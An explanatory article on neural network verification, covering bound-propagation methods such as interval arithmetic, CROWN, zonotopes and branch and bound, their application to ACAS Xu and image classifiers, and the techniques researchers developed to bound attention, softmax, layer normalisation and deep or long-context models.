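# How the neural network verification community responded to large language models

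## What neural network verifiers prove and how language models differ

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given set. It grew out of formal methods, the older discipline of proving ordinary programs correct. Testing, the usual way to check a network, covers only the inputs that somebody tried, so it can find errors but cannot show that there are none. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on this point.

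A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and passes every result through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights and constants, which are together called the network's parameters. The most important non-linear function in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An image classifier takes pixel brightnesses as inputs and outputs a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

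### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network f and a specification, which is a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, or to find a counterexample, an x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y. It cannot run the network on every input in X, because X is usually infinite, or finite only because computers store numbers with finitely many bits.

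Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at a given input if its answer stays the same for every allowed change to that input. If the network labels an image x₀ "dog", X is the set of all images in which each pixel is within a small number ε of its counterpart in x₀, and Y is the set of outputs in which "dog" has the highest score. The "dog" score minus each rival score must then stay above 0 throughout X, so a verifier can look for the smallest value of each difference and check its sign. The proof does not show that "dog" was the right label, and it covers only x₀ and its neighbours, so the next image needs a new proof.

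Finding that smallest value exactly is hard. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every case. Because of this difficulty, verifiers differ in what they guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound, so the usefulness of a sound but incomplete verifier depends on how often it reaches a definite answer. An "unknown" result means only that the verifier's estimates were too rough to decide, and is not evidence against the network.

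Most soundness guarantees in this literature also apply only to an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the network on a chip rounds at every step. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such discrepancies in an attack, building networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed network would do. An attacker has to plant such a backdoor deliberately, so the result does not show that proofs about ordinary networks usually fail in practice.

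### Four ways to bound a network

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation. Layer by layer, they compute bounds on the network's values that hold for every input in X. If the output bounds lie inside Y, the property holds. The main difficulty is keeping the bounds tight, as a toy network can show. It has one input x, two hidden units h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y = h₁ − h₂. The hidden units are always equal, so y is always 0. For x in [1, 2], the property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.1.

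Interval bound propagation keeps one lower and one upper limit for each value. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie in [1, 2]. Their smallest possible difference is 1 − 2 and their largest is 2 − 1, so the method returns [−1, 1] for y. This result is sound but useless, because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, although no single x makes one of them 1 and the other 2. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, a paper from 2018, calls this the "dependency problem". The advantage of intervals is speed. If the values entering a layer have centres μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and constants b, the new centres are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is W with every sign made positive. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) estimate that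 the method takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. They also found that the looseness depends on the network. If the training procedure penalises wide intervals, training adjusts the network until the intervals are tight.

Linear relaxation replaces each non-linear operation with straight lines above and below it, so every bound remains a linear function of x. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, the best-known version. When a ReLU's input cannot be negative, its output equals its input and no approximation is necessary. In the toy network x is at least 1, so h₁ = x, h₂ = x, and y = x − x = 0 exactly. Approximation is necessary when the input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u. The line u(z − l)/(u − l) then bounds the ReLU from above, and a line αz,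 with any slope α from 0 to 1, bounds it from below. CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards through the layers, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of each weight, until two linear functions of the input bound the output from above and below.

The slope α affects how tight the bounds are. If x ranges over [−1, 1] instead, the upper line is (x + 1)/2. With α = ½, the output satisfies y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and by symmetry y ≥ −½. With α = 0, the upper limit on y rises back to 1, which is no better than the interval bound. A successor, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient descent, the same step-by-step method used to train networks. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks α-CROWN's bounds as the tightest among incomplete verifiers, though they take more computation, and interval bounds as the fastest and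 loosest.

Zonotopes also keep the dependence, by writing each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1, which several values can share. For x in [1, 2] this gives x = 1.5 + 0.5e. Both hidden units have this same expression, so the subtraction cancels it and y is again exactly 0. For x in [−1, 1] the ReLU bends inside the range. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains a construction that encloses the bend in a parallelogram and adds a new unknown for the error, so that h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e₁ and h₂ = 0.25 + 0.5e + 0.25e₂. Subtracting removes the shared terms but leaves the two errors, so the computed range for y is [−0.5, 0.5]. In a deep network, every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative adds another unknown, and verifiers have to discard some of these to stay fast, which loses precision.

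When a single pass gives bounds that are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. For x in [−1, 1], one split at 0 is enough, because both hidden units equal x when x is at least 0 and both equal 0 when x is at most 0, so y is 0 either way. In the general scheme of Bunel and colleagues, the verifier splits either the input region or an undecided ReLU, drops every case in which the bounds already prove the property, and stops if it finds a counterexample. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient than splitting a high-dimensional input and ultimately yields a complete verifier, because only a linear problem remains once every ReLU is decided. However, n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. Splitting is also a poor substitute for good bounds.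 On the original range [1, 2], a verifier using only intervals needs ten equal pieces to show that y never exceeds 0.1, and cutting each of 100 inputs into ten would make 10¹⁰⁰ pieces.

### The field before language models

Neural network verification became known through work on small networks, such as those built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored neural networks as a replacement for a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. The prototype consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Each network outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and four for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system selects the option with the lowest score.

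Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. In Albarghouthi's version, the threshold is 1,500 and the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away. They proved this property for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. They also proved, in under eight hours, that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. For another property they found a counterexample. Their method is sound and complete in theory, but their program used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and they left a true guarantee of soundness to future work. These checks were possible because aviation engineers could define a bad advisory in numbers.

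The other common test case was image classification under small pixel changes, where the networks were much larger and the guarantees weaker. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers of up to 17 million parameters to be easy to verify. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, they could prove that almost 98% of test images would be labelled correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.1. The share was 32% for changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and about 6% for changes of up to 1/255 on a downscaled version of the large ImageNet collection. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of what a verifier achieved. The result also depends on the size of the permitted change, ε, as Bunel and colleagues found when they varied it on a single network.

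Researchers have run the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) every year since 2020 to compare verifiers on shared problems, using standard file formats and hardware of equal cost. The organisers present the results at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which is held alongside the larger International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the competition's networks had reached 140 million parameters by 2022.

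### What changes with a language model

A language model is also a neural network, but its input is text. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually with tens of thousands of entries or more. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then computes with these like any other network.

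Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. One kind resembles the layers described above and works on each position in the text separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one position with the key of another, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score for how much the second position matters to the first. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive weights that sum to 1, where the i-th weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sₖ) over all k. The position's output is the average of the values under these weights. In "the vase fell off the shelf because it was crooked", attention can carry information about "shelf" to the position of "it".

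To generate text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the text reaches a set limit. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs, and each run depends on every draw before it.

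Language models differ from the older networks in four ways that shaped later verification research. They are larger, they use the attention operation, their input is discrete, and their output is a random sequence with no agreed definition of correctness.

The largest network listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. More computing power solves only part of the problem, because every approximate step makes the verifier's bounds somewhat looser and a larger model has more steps.

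Basic verification methods assume that a network multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, as a ReLU network does, so that everything is linear except where the ReLUs bend. Attention multiplies uncertain values by one another, then exponentiates and divides. If a query entry and a key entry both equal x, and x lies in [−1, 1], their product x² lies in [0, 1], but interval multiplication gives [−1, 1]. Splitting the problem into linear cases, which works for ReLUs, doesn't work for a product because it does not consist of finitely many linear pieces. Researchers had to derive new bounds for products and softmax before they could verify a transformer.

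Text also lacks the smooth neighbourhood that made ε a natural choice for images. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel brightness can, and inserting just the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. One remedy is to allow only synonym substitutions. The number of variants is then finite but grows exponentially with the length of the sentence. Twenty words with five options each give about 95 trillion sentences. Albarghouthi describes how to avoid checking each variant by drawing a box around the embeddings (numerical representations) of each word's synonyms and verifying the whole box. The box contains every permitted sentence, along with many points that correspond to no sentence. It could be arbitrarily loose if words with similar meanings did not have similar embeddings.

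The output is a harder problem because the older work took Y for granted. A classifier picks one label from a short list, while a language model samples its reply from an enormous set of possible texts, so the same prompt can produce a good reply once and a bad one the next time. Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness, but a tiny change in the scores can still change one token and, with it, the rest of the reply. It is also unclear which texts belong in Y. Before chatbots were common, Albarghouthi pointed out that nobody can mathematically define a correct translation from English into Hindi, which is why people train networks to translate. Verifiers of image classifiers could rely on robustness, which requires only that the answer stay the same. But two replies to the same question can differ in every word and both be fine, so checking robustness for generated text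 requires a definition of "the same" and an oracle to apply it. An oracle is a rule, a classifier or a person that decides whether a given reply violates the specification.

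## How bounds are carried through attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method for verifying transformers. It extended linear relaxation, the approach behind CROWN, by deriving straight-line bounds for the operations that older networks lack. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that uses zonotopes instead. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe DeepT as notably faster than the method of Shi and colleagues but no better at proving robustness. Most later papers keep the linear framework and tighten the bounds for one operation.

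When a verifier reaches an attention layer, it already has bounds on every entry of the queries, keys and values. It has to carry these bounds through the products of queries and keys, then softmax, then the products of the resulting weights with the values. Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread and so adds squares, a square root and another division.

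### Products

Suppose x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d]. Then x − a and y − c are both at least 0, and so is their product. Expanding (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on xy. The other pairs of endpoints give three more bounds in the same way, and together the four are the McCormick inequalities:

- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd
- xy ≤ dx + ay − ad
- xy ≤ cx + by − bc

The endpoints are fixed numbers, so each right-hand side is linear in x and y and describes a plane. The verifier can replace the product with a plane and keep substituting earlier linear bounds for x and y, as CROWN does.

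Shi and colleagues bound xy with one plane on each side, cx + ay − ac below and dx + ay − ad above. They proved that no other bounding plane is closer to xy on average over the rectangle of allowed values, although the other two McCormick planes are equally close. The average gap is (b − a)(d − c)/4, so halving both ranges cuts the error to a quarter. An attention score sums one such product for every entry of the query, so the errors add up too.

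The plane that is best on average can still be a poor choice for a particular proof. Suppose again that a query entry and a key entry both equal t, with t in [−1, 1]. Their product is t², which is never below 0. The first lower plane, −x − y − 1, becomes −2t − 1 and falls to −3 at t = 1. The second, x + y − 1, becomes 2t − 1 and falls to −3 at t = −1. Averaging the two planes cancels t and gives a constant lower bound of −1, which is much better than either plane alone but no better than interval multiplication.

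Huang and colleagues built their method on such blends. Every blend of the two lower planes is a valid lower bound with the same average gap, so the verifier can choose a separate proportion for each product. It adjusts all the proportions by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final margin, which is the correct class's score minus its rival's. They also tried planes tangent to a curved bound on xy. The curved bound's average gap is one third smaller than that of the fixed planes, but linear relaxation can use only the tangent planes, whose average gap is no smaller.

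These papers compare methods on small transformers that classify Yelp reviews and film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative. The verifier searches for the largest distance that one word's embedding can move in any direction while the label provably stays the same. This distance, the certified radius, depends on the method as well as the model, because looser bounds give a smaller radius on the same network.

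Shi and colleagues trained their models from scratch, with one to three layers, four attention heads (copies of the attention operation that run in parallel) and layer widths of 256 and 512. On the one-layer Yelp model, their method certified an average radius of 0.483 in straight-line distance, compared with 0.0003 for interval bound propagation. The nearest vocabulary word that changed the label when substituted was on average 1.005 away from the original word. The true safe radius therefore averages at most that distance, and their method certified about half of it.

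Huang and colleagues used the same set-up, with text models of one to three layers. Their blended planes increased the average radius by 0.5% on the one-layer SST model and by 9% on the three-layer Yelp model. The tangent planes usually gained less, and on the one-layer SST model they did worse than the fixed planes. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes. In theory the blend can never do worse than the fixed planes, since it includes them as a special case, but gradient descent sometimes fails to find the best proportions.

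Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derived the same blends in a different way. The tightest upper bound at each point is the lower of the two upper planes, U₁ and U₂, but carrying both planes through every product would make the number of combinations grow exponentially. The lower of the two equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). A verifier can bound that ReLU from below by a line αz, where z is the ReLU's input and α is between 0 and 1, as in an ordinary network. Substituting the line gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, a blend of the planes. The planes of Shi and colleagues correspond to α = 0. This reformulation lets verifiers apply existing techniques for choosing ReLU slopes to attention.

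The BuFFeT method has two versions. The quick version sets each α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the ReLU and its bounding lines. If the verifier has only separate ranges for the query and key entries, the two areas are always equal, so this rule can favor one value only with tighter joint information about those entries. The slow version tunes every α by gradient descent.

Liu and colleagues tested text models with one, two, three and six layers, eight heads and a width of 512. They also tested a sentiment classifier based on TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers, twelve heads and widths of 312 and 1,200. With one layer, their method improved little or not at all on the fixed planes. With six layers, the slow version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the quick version up to 1.8 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. These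 are the best cases among 140 tasks per model, so typical gains were smaller. On the six-layer SST model, finding the radius took an average of 974 seconds with the slow version, 13 with the quick version and 11 with the fixed planes.

### Softmax

The exponential function curves upwards, so a straight line between two points on its graph lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. For a score s in [−0.5, 0.5], the upper line runs from 0.61 to 1.65, and the tangent at 0 is 1 + s. A tangent can drop below 0 even though the exponential cannot. This is a problem because the exponentials appear in a denominator, and the verifier cannot bound a division by something that might be 0. Shi and colleagues therefore place the point of contact less than 1 above the lowest possible score, which keeps the tangent positive throughout the range.

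This restriction has little effect when the range is narrow but makes the bound much looser when it is wide. If s lies in [−3, 3], the tangent has to touch the curve near −2, so at s = 3 it gives a lower bound of about 0.8 when the true value is about 20.

Division is harder to bound than multiplication. A plane that bounds a product need only be checked at the four corners of the rectangle, but the worst point for a quotient can lie away from the corners. Shi and colleagues therefore bound the reciprocal of the denominator, again with a line above and a tangent below, and then treat the division as another product.

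The order in which a verifier does these steps matters. Let the scores of two tokens, s₁ and s₂, both lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. The weight of the first token is exp(s₁) divided by exp(s₁) + exp(s₂). The numerator lies between 0.61 and 1.65, and the denominator between 1.21 and 3.30. Dividing the smallest numerator by the largest denominator gives a lower bound of 0.18, and dividing the largest by the smallest gives an upper bound of 1.36, which no weight can reach because weights are positive and sum to 1. This is the dependency problem again, because s₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

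Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) removes the repetition. The weight becomes 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), where the scores appear only as a difference. That difference lies in [−1, 1], so the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. This range is exact because the weight reaches each end when one score is at its maximum and the other is at its minimum. With more tokens, the denominator becomes 1 plus one exponential for each of the other tokens.

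DeepT used this form of softmax, which also saves a multiplication (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*). DeepT also required the weights to sum to 1, which the method of Shi and colleagues did not. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average must be 10. But if the verifier lets each weight range separately over [0.27, 0.73], the computed average can be anything from 5.4 to 14.6.

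Linear relaxation needs bounds on the attention weight that vary with the scores, so a fixed range is not enough. The older linear methods bound the exponentials with straight lines and then bound the reciprocal of their sum the same way, so the second approximation magnifies the errors of the first. Wei and colleagues instead derive one curved bound for the entire softmax and approximate it only once, with a tangent plane.

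They found two ways to build the curved bound. One keeps the weight as the reciprocal of a sum of exponentials. The other bounds the logarithm of the weight, which for two tokens is −log(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)), and then converts back. In the two-token example, the true weight is 0.5 when both scores are 0. The linear bounds there are 0.35 and 0.73, the reciprocal bounds are 0.39 and 0.61, and the logarithmic bounds are 0.44 and 0.56.

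The improvement was large on images and small on text. Wei and colleagues trained three classifiers of handwritten digits, each with a single attention block, ranging from two heads with four-number keys to four heads with sixteen-number keys. On the middle-sized network, the share of test images proved robust to pixel changes of up to 5/256 rose from 30% to 72%. Their text model, an SST classifier with an attention block the size of the smallest image classifier's, gained at most 2.2 percentage points at any radius.

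Liu and colleagues also saw only a small effect when they added the logarithmic bounds to their own verifier for a three-layer SST model. At a fixed radius, these softmax bounds raised the lower bound on the margin by 1.2% on average. Tuning the product planes raised it by 0.5%, and doing both raised it by 1.6%. The techniques therefore complement each other, but neither removed much of the looseness on this model.

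GaLileo, a framework that Zhang, Shen and colleagues published in 2024, also treats softmax as a single function of several variables and derives linear bounds for it directly. Its original code is not public. The available comparison comes from *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), which tested a reimplementation on artificial attention problems with no trained network. With four tokens, the reimplementation proved the required property in 16.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for the logarithmic bounds and 18.0% for the paper's own method.

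That method looks directly for the smallest possible weighted average of the values, because the verifier does not need the individual weights. If one score rises while the others stay fixed, the average moves steadily towards that token's value. The minimum must therefore occur with each score at the top or bottom of its range. This still leaves 2ᴷ combinations for K tokens, but the smallest average always gives the tokens with the lowest values their highest scores and the rest their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the verifier only has to try K + 1 cut-off points.

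For example, let three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 6, with every score in [−0.5, 0.5]. Setting all the scores to −0.5 gives a weighted average of 3. Raising the first score to 0.5 gives 2.27, raising the first two gives 2.20, and raising all three gives 3 again, so the minimum is 2.20. A verifier that used separate ranges for the three weights would compute a lower bound of 1.40, and adding the constraint that the weights sum to 1 would raise the bound only to 2.05.

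In a real network the values are uncertain too, so the verifier uses a lower bound for each one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi proved that no sound method can do better if it knows only these lower bounds and a separate range for each score. Any improvement has to use information the ranges discard, such as which scores rise together and how the scores vary with the values.

The experiments used only image models with a single attention block. On a classifier that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 from 16 image patches, with pixel changes of up to 0.03, the share of correctly classified images with a proof rose from 20% under CROWN to 78%. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it rose from 3% to 13%. Another experiment, on small pictures of clothing, used a block that also included the ordinary layers after attention, with a width of 32 and four heads. For changes of up to 0.02, the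 share of all test images with a proof rose from 5.6% to 14%. In the same kind of block trained on digits, the time per image rose from 0.11 to 1.13 seconds. Almost all of the extra time went into computing the ranges that the method takes as input, rather than into the sorting and the K + 1 trials.

### Links between positions

The operations described so far act on one position in the text at a time, but attention makes every position depend on every other. In CROWN's backward substitution, the verifier has to store tables of how each position at one layer depends on each position at every earlier layer. For n positions, the number of tables grows with n².

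Shi and colleagues reduced the computation by working forwards inside attention layers and backwards everywhere else. Inside an attention layer, their verifier stores each result as a linear function of the words that are allowed to change. When the backward pass reaches an attention layer, it uses these stored functions to go directly to the input. The number of tables then grows only with n, provided that few words change.

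Using only forward passes would be faster still, but the bounds would be looser. At each layer, a forward pass multiplies the gap between the upper and lower bounds by the absolute sizes of the weights, so errors can only accumulate. A backward pass keeps the signs, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel. Shi and colleagues compared the methods on small Yelp models with their widths cut by three quarters. The forward method took 12 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.599. The backward method took 140 seconds and reached 0.947, while combining the two took 26 seconds and reached 0.946.

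### Branch and bound on curved functions

Another remedy for loose bounds is branch and bound, which usually splits ReLUs. Shi, Jin and colleagues extended it to other operations in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2025). Their method, GenBaB, divides the range of an input to a curved function, such as an exponential or a product, and bounds the function separately on each part.

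The earlier product t² shows why this can work. The first lower McCormick plane is 0 on [0, 1], and the second is 0 on [−1, 0], so splitting once at t = 0 proves that t² is never negative, which none of the blends could do. But unlike a ReLU, a curved function never becomes exactly linear, so the verifier may have to divide the same range many times. It also has to decide where to split each operation it chooses.

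Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say such searches can give complete answers on small problems but do not scale to full softmax attention. They compared their method with a branch-and-bound version of α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, on small attention blocks. On 24 problems with four tokens and a width of 32, the search proved 29% with a limit of 600 seconds each and took 395 seconds on average. Their own method proved 50% in 0.04 seconds each, and α-CROWN without splitting proved 25%. However, they chose these settings themselves, and on another block α-CROWN proved more than their method did, 41% against 34%. The comparison is therefore good evidence that search is slow even on tiny attention blocks, but weaker evidence about which verifier is best overall.

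### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the list of numbers at one position, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by a trained constant and adds another. Subtracting the mean is linear and loses no precision in the bounds. The difficulty is σ, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, plus a tiny constant that prevents division by 0.

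If an entry might lie on either side of the mean, the linear method can only establish that its squared distance from the mean is at least 0. When this is true of many entries, the lower bound on σ becomes very small, and in the extreme case only the tiny constant remains. If that constant is 0.00001, the verifier has to allow for a σ of about 0.003, and dividing by it stretches the range of every entry more than 300-fold. The real σ could be that small only if all the entries were almost equal, which the separate bounds on each entry cannot rule out.

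Shi and colleagues dealt with this by removing only the division by σ from layer normalisation, which made it entirely linear. The certified radii were significantly larger than with standard normalisation, while accuracy fell slightly on Yelp and rose slightly on SST. A developer who is free to train a new classifier can therefore make it easier to verify with little loss of accuracy.

Leaving the division out of layer normalisation also limits what the published results cover. A proof about a model without the division does not carry over to an existing language model that has it, and deleting the division from a trained model would change its outputs. Huang and colleagues used the same experimental set-up, and Liu and colleagues also left the variance out of normalisation in their models of one to six layers. The image models of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had no layer normalisation.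 Much of the measured progress on attention therefore comes from networks that lacked one of the hardest operations to bound.

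## Why bounds widen with depth and how large a model they reach

A language model stacks many blocks of the same kind, each made of attention followed by ordinary layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12. Each block receives bounds that are already too wide and widens them further, so the errors multiply.

### How errors compound

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and let a layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. The next layer adds y₁ and y₂ to get 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic bounds y₁ and y₂ each by [−2, 2] and treats them as independent, so it returns [−4, 4] for the sum.

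Suppose a network applies this sum-and-difference layer 12 times. Each pair of layers doubles both numbers, so the first output is 64x₁ and lies in [−64, 64]. Interval arithmetic doubles the range at every layer and ends with [−4096, 4096]. This is 64 times too wide, although each layer adds an excess factor of only about 1.4 on average.

If every layer makes the bounds k times wider than necessary, 12 layers make them k¹² times too wide. This factor is about 3 for k = 1.1, 130 for k = 1.5 and 4,096 for k = 2. To stay within a factor of 2 after 12 layers, each layer can add no more than about 6% of unnecessary width.

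Bounds can also lose correlations at residual connections, which add a block's input x back to its result g(x). If x lies in [−1, 1] and g(x) = −x/2, the sum is x/2 and its range halves. Interval arithmetic treats x and g(x) as independent, so it gives [−1.5, 1.5]. After 12 such blocks the true range is about ±0.0002 and the computed one is ±130. Linear relaxation and zonotopes give the exact range here because the example is linear. In a real block, g contains products, softmax and normalisation, and each approximation adds an error that x cannot cancel.

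The excess factor also tends to rise as the bounds widen, because wider ranges make the approximations of products and softmax looser. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this on a tiny two-block transformer, using a kind of zonotope described below. When the permitted change to each input number rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the average width of the output bounds rose from 0.88 to 2,767.

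Layer normalisation can limit this growth. Before the trained rescaling, the d normalised entries at a position sum to 0 and their squares sum to at most d, so no entry can exceed √(d − 1) in size. Adding this cap and the constraint that attention weights sum to 1 reduced the width from 2,767 to 8.9. The cap does not depend on the number of preceding blocks, but it is loose for larger models. In GPT-2, where d is 768, it allows values up to 27.7, while a typical normalised entry is about 1 in size.

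### Contexts of any length

State-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to transformers, read one token at a time and store what they have read in a fixed-size state. Processing a long context therefore resembles running a very deep network with one layer per token. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies when interval bounds stay useful regardless of context length.

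In Mamba, each number h in the state follows the rule hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ. The model computes aₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, and uₜ from the current token and a few before it. Suppose aₜ is always 0.9 and an attacker can change uₜ by up to 0.01 in either direction. The half-width r of the bounds on h then becomes 0.9r + 0.01 at each step. Starting from 0, it approaches 0.1 but never exceeds it, however long the input is. Because each state number evolves separately and aₜ is never negative, this rule creates no cancelling errors that interval bounds would overlook. The bounds lose precision only when computing the ranges of aₜ and uₜ, although Xie and Alanwar found that this loss can be large.

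Other recurrent designs behave differently. In one example, each step rotates a two-number state and multiplies it by 0.85. A box whose sides keep fixed directions has to grow to contain the rotated set, here by a factor of 1.2 per step. If the attacker can change each input by up to ε, the true state never moves more than 4.7ε from 0, but after 100 steps the box reaches about 200 million times ε. Discs avoid the problem because a rotated disc is still a disc. Their radius is at most π/2 times too large, however many steps follow. Xie and Alanwar also constructed an LSTM, an older recurrent design, for which the interval bounds settle at a width of at least 0.94 for any non-zero perturbation.

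One certificate for Mamba-like models covers any number of repetitions of a perturbed stretch of context, including infinitely many, with a fixed amount of computation. Another version covers every context made from a given set of tokens, but in tests it was informative mainly when the set contained a single token. There is therefore still no useful guarantee for arbitrary long texts.

Training can also keep these bounds tight, as Xie and Alanwar showed on one task with small models of a related type, minGRU. The share of documents certified for every number of repetitions stayed within a few percentage points of the share certified without added context. Accuracy exceeded 80% in every run, while Mamba's fell below 78% in two of three runs. Some of the stability comes from forgetting, since minGRU models with memory capped at 512 tokens retained no detectable evidence of a document after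 4,096 tokens.

### Why memory is a separate limit

Linear relaxation and zonotopes record how each value depends on the input. These records take up memory, and verifiers can run out of memory long before the bounds become useless.

Undecided ReLUs add unknowns to a zonotope. Products add even more if the verifier represents them exactly, because multiplying an expression of h₁ terms by one of h₂ terms gives h₁h₂ terms. In GPT-2, with 768 numbers per token, a single attention score would need about 590,000 terms. Verifiers usually keep the largest terms and replace the others with one independent error per entry, which saves memory but discards the correlations that made the zonotope precise.

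Zhang and colleagues tested this approach on a transformer with four blocks, pushing the set through one block after another. They tried to prove that each attention head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token when every input number changes by up to 0.005. They succeeded in 12.5% of cases in the third block and in none in the fourth. A search for counterexamples had found none in 95% of cases in the third block and 80% in the fourth, so most of the failures came from the method rather than the network.

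Linear relaxation needs memory for tables of coefficients as well as for the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN on a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights, about a billion numbers, occupy 4 GB, but verifying 2,048 inputs together took 26.8 GB. The graphics processors (GPUs) available in the 2026 verification competition have 16 or 24 GB, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's network has more parameters than GPT-2, but it has only one hidden layer, so errors don't compound from layer to layer.

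Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several GPUs. One of these, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficient tables. With two GPUs, peak memory fell to 13.5 GB on each. The verifier also needs bounds on the inputs of any ReLUs between the split layers. Computing these precisely would require much communication between the GPUs, so their program uses intervals there instead. On networks with 256 units per layer, the final bounds matched the single-GPU bounds almost exactly for the two-layer models, but differed by up to 5.6 for the four-layer models and by up to 792 for a six-layer model. The bounds remained sound, but at six layers they were far too loose to be useful.

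The other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the stored weights and reassembles them one layer at a time. Its bounds matched the single-GPU bounds bit for bit, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39%. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used the technique to complete a branch-and-bound proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. But every GPU must still hold the full coefficient tables and one complete layer, so adding more GPUs eventually stops helping. During branch and bound, the tunable slopes of α-CROWN, which this technique does not split, took more memory than the weights.

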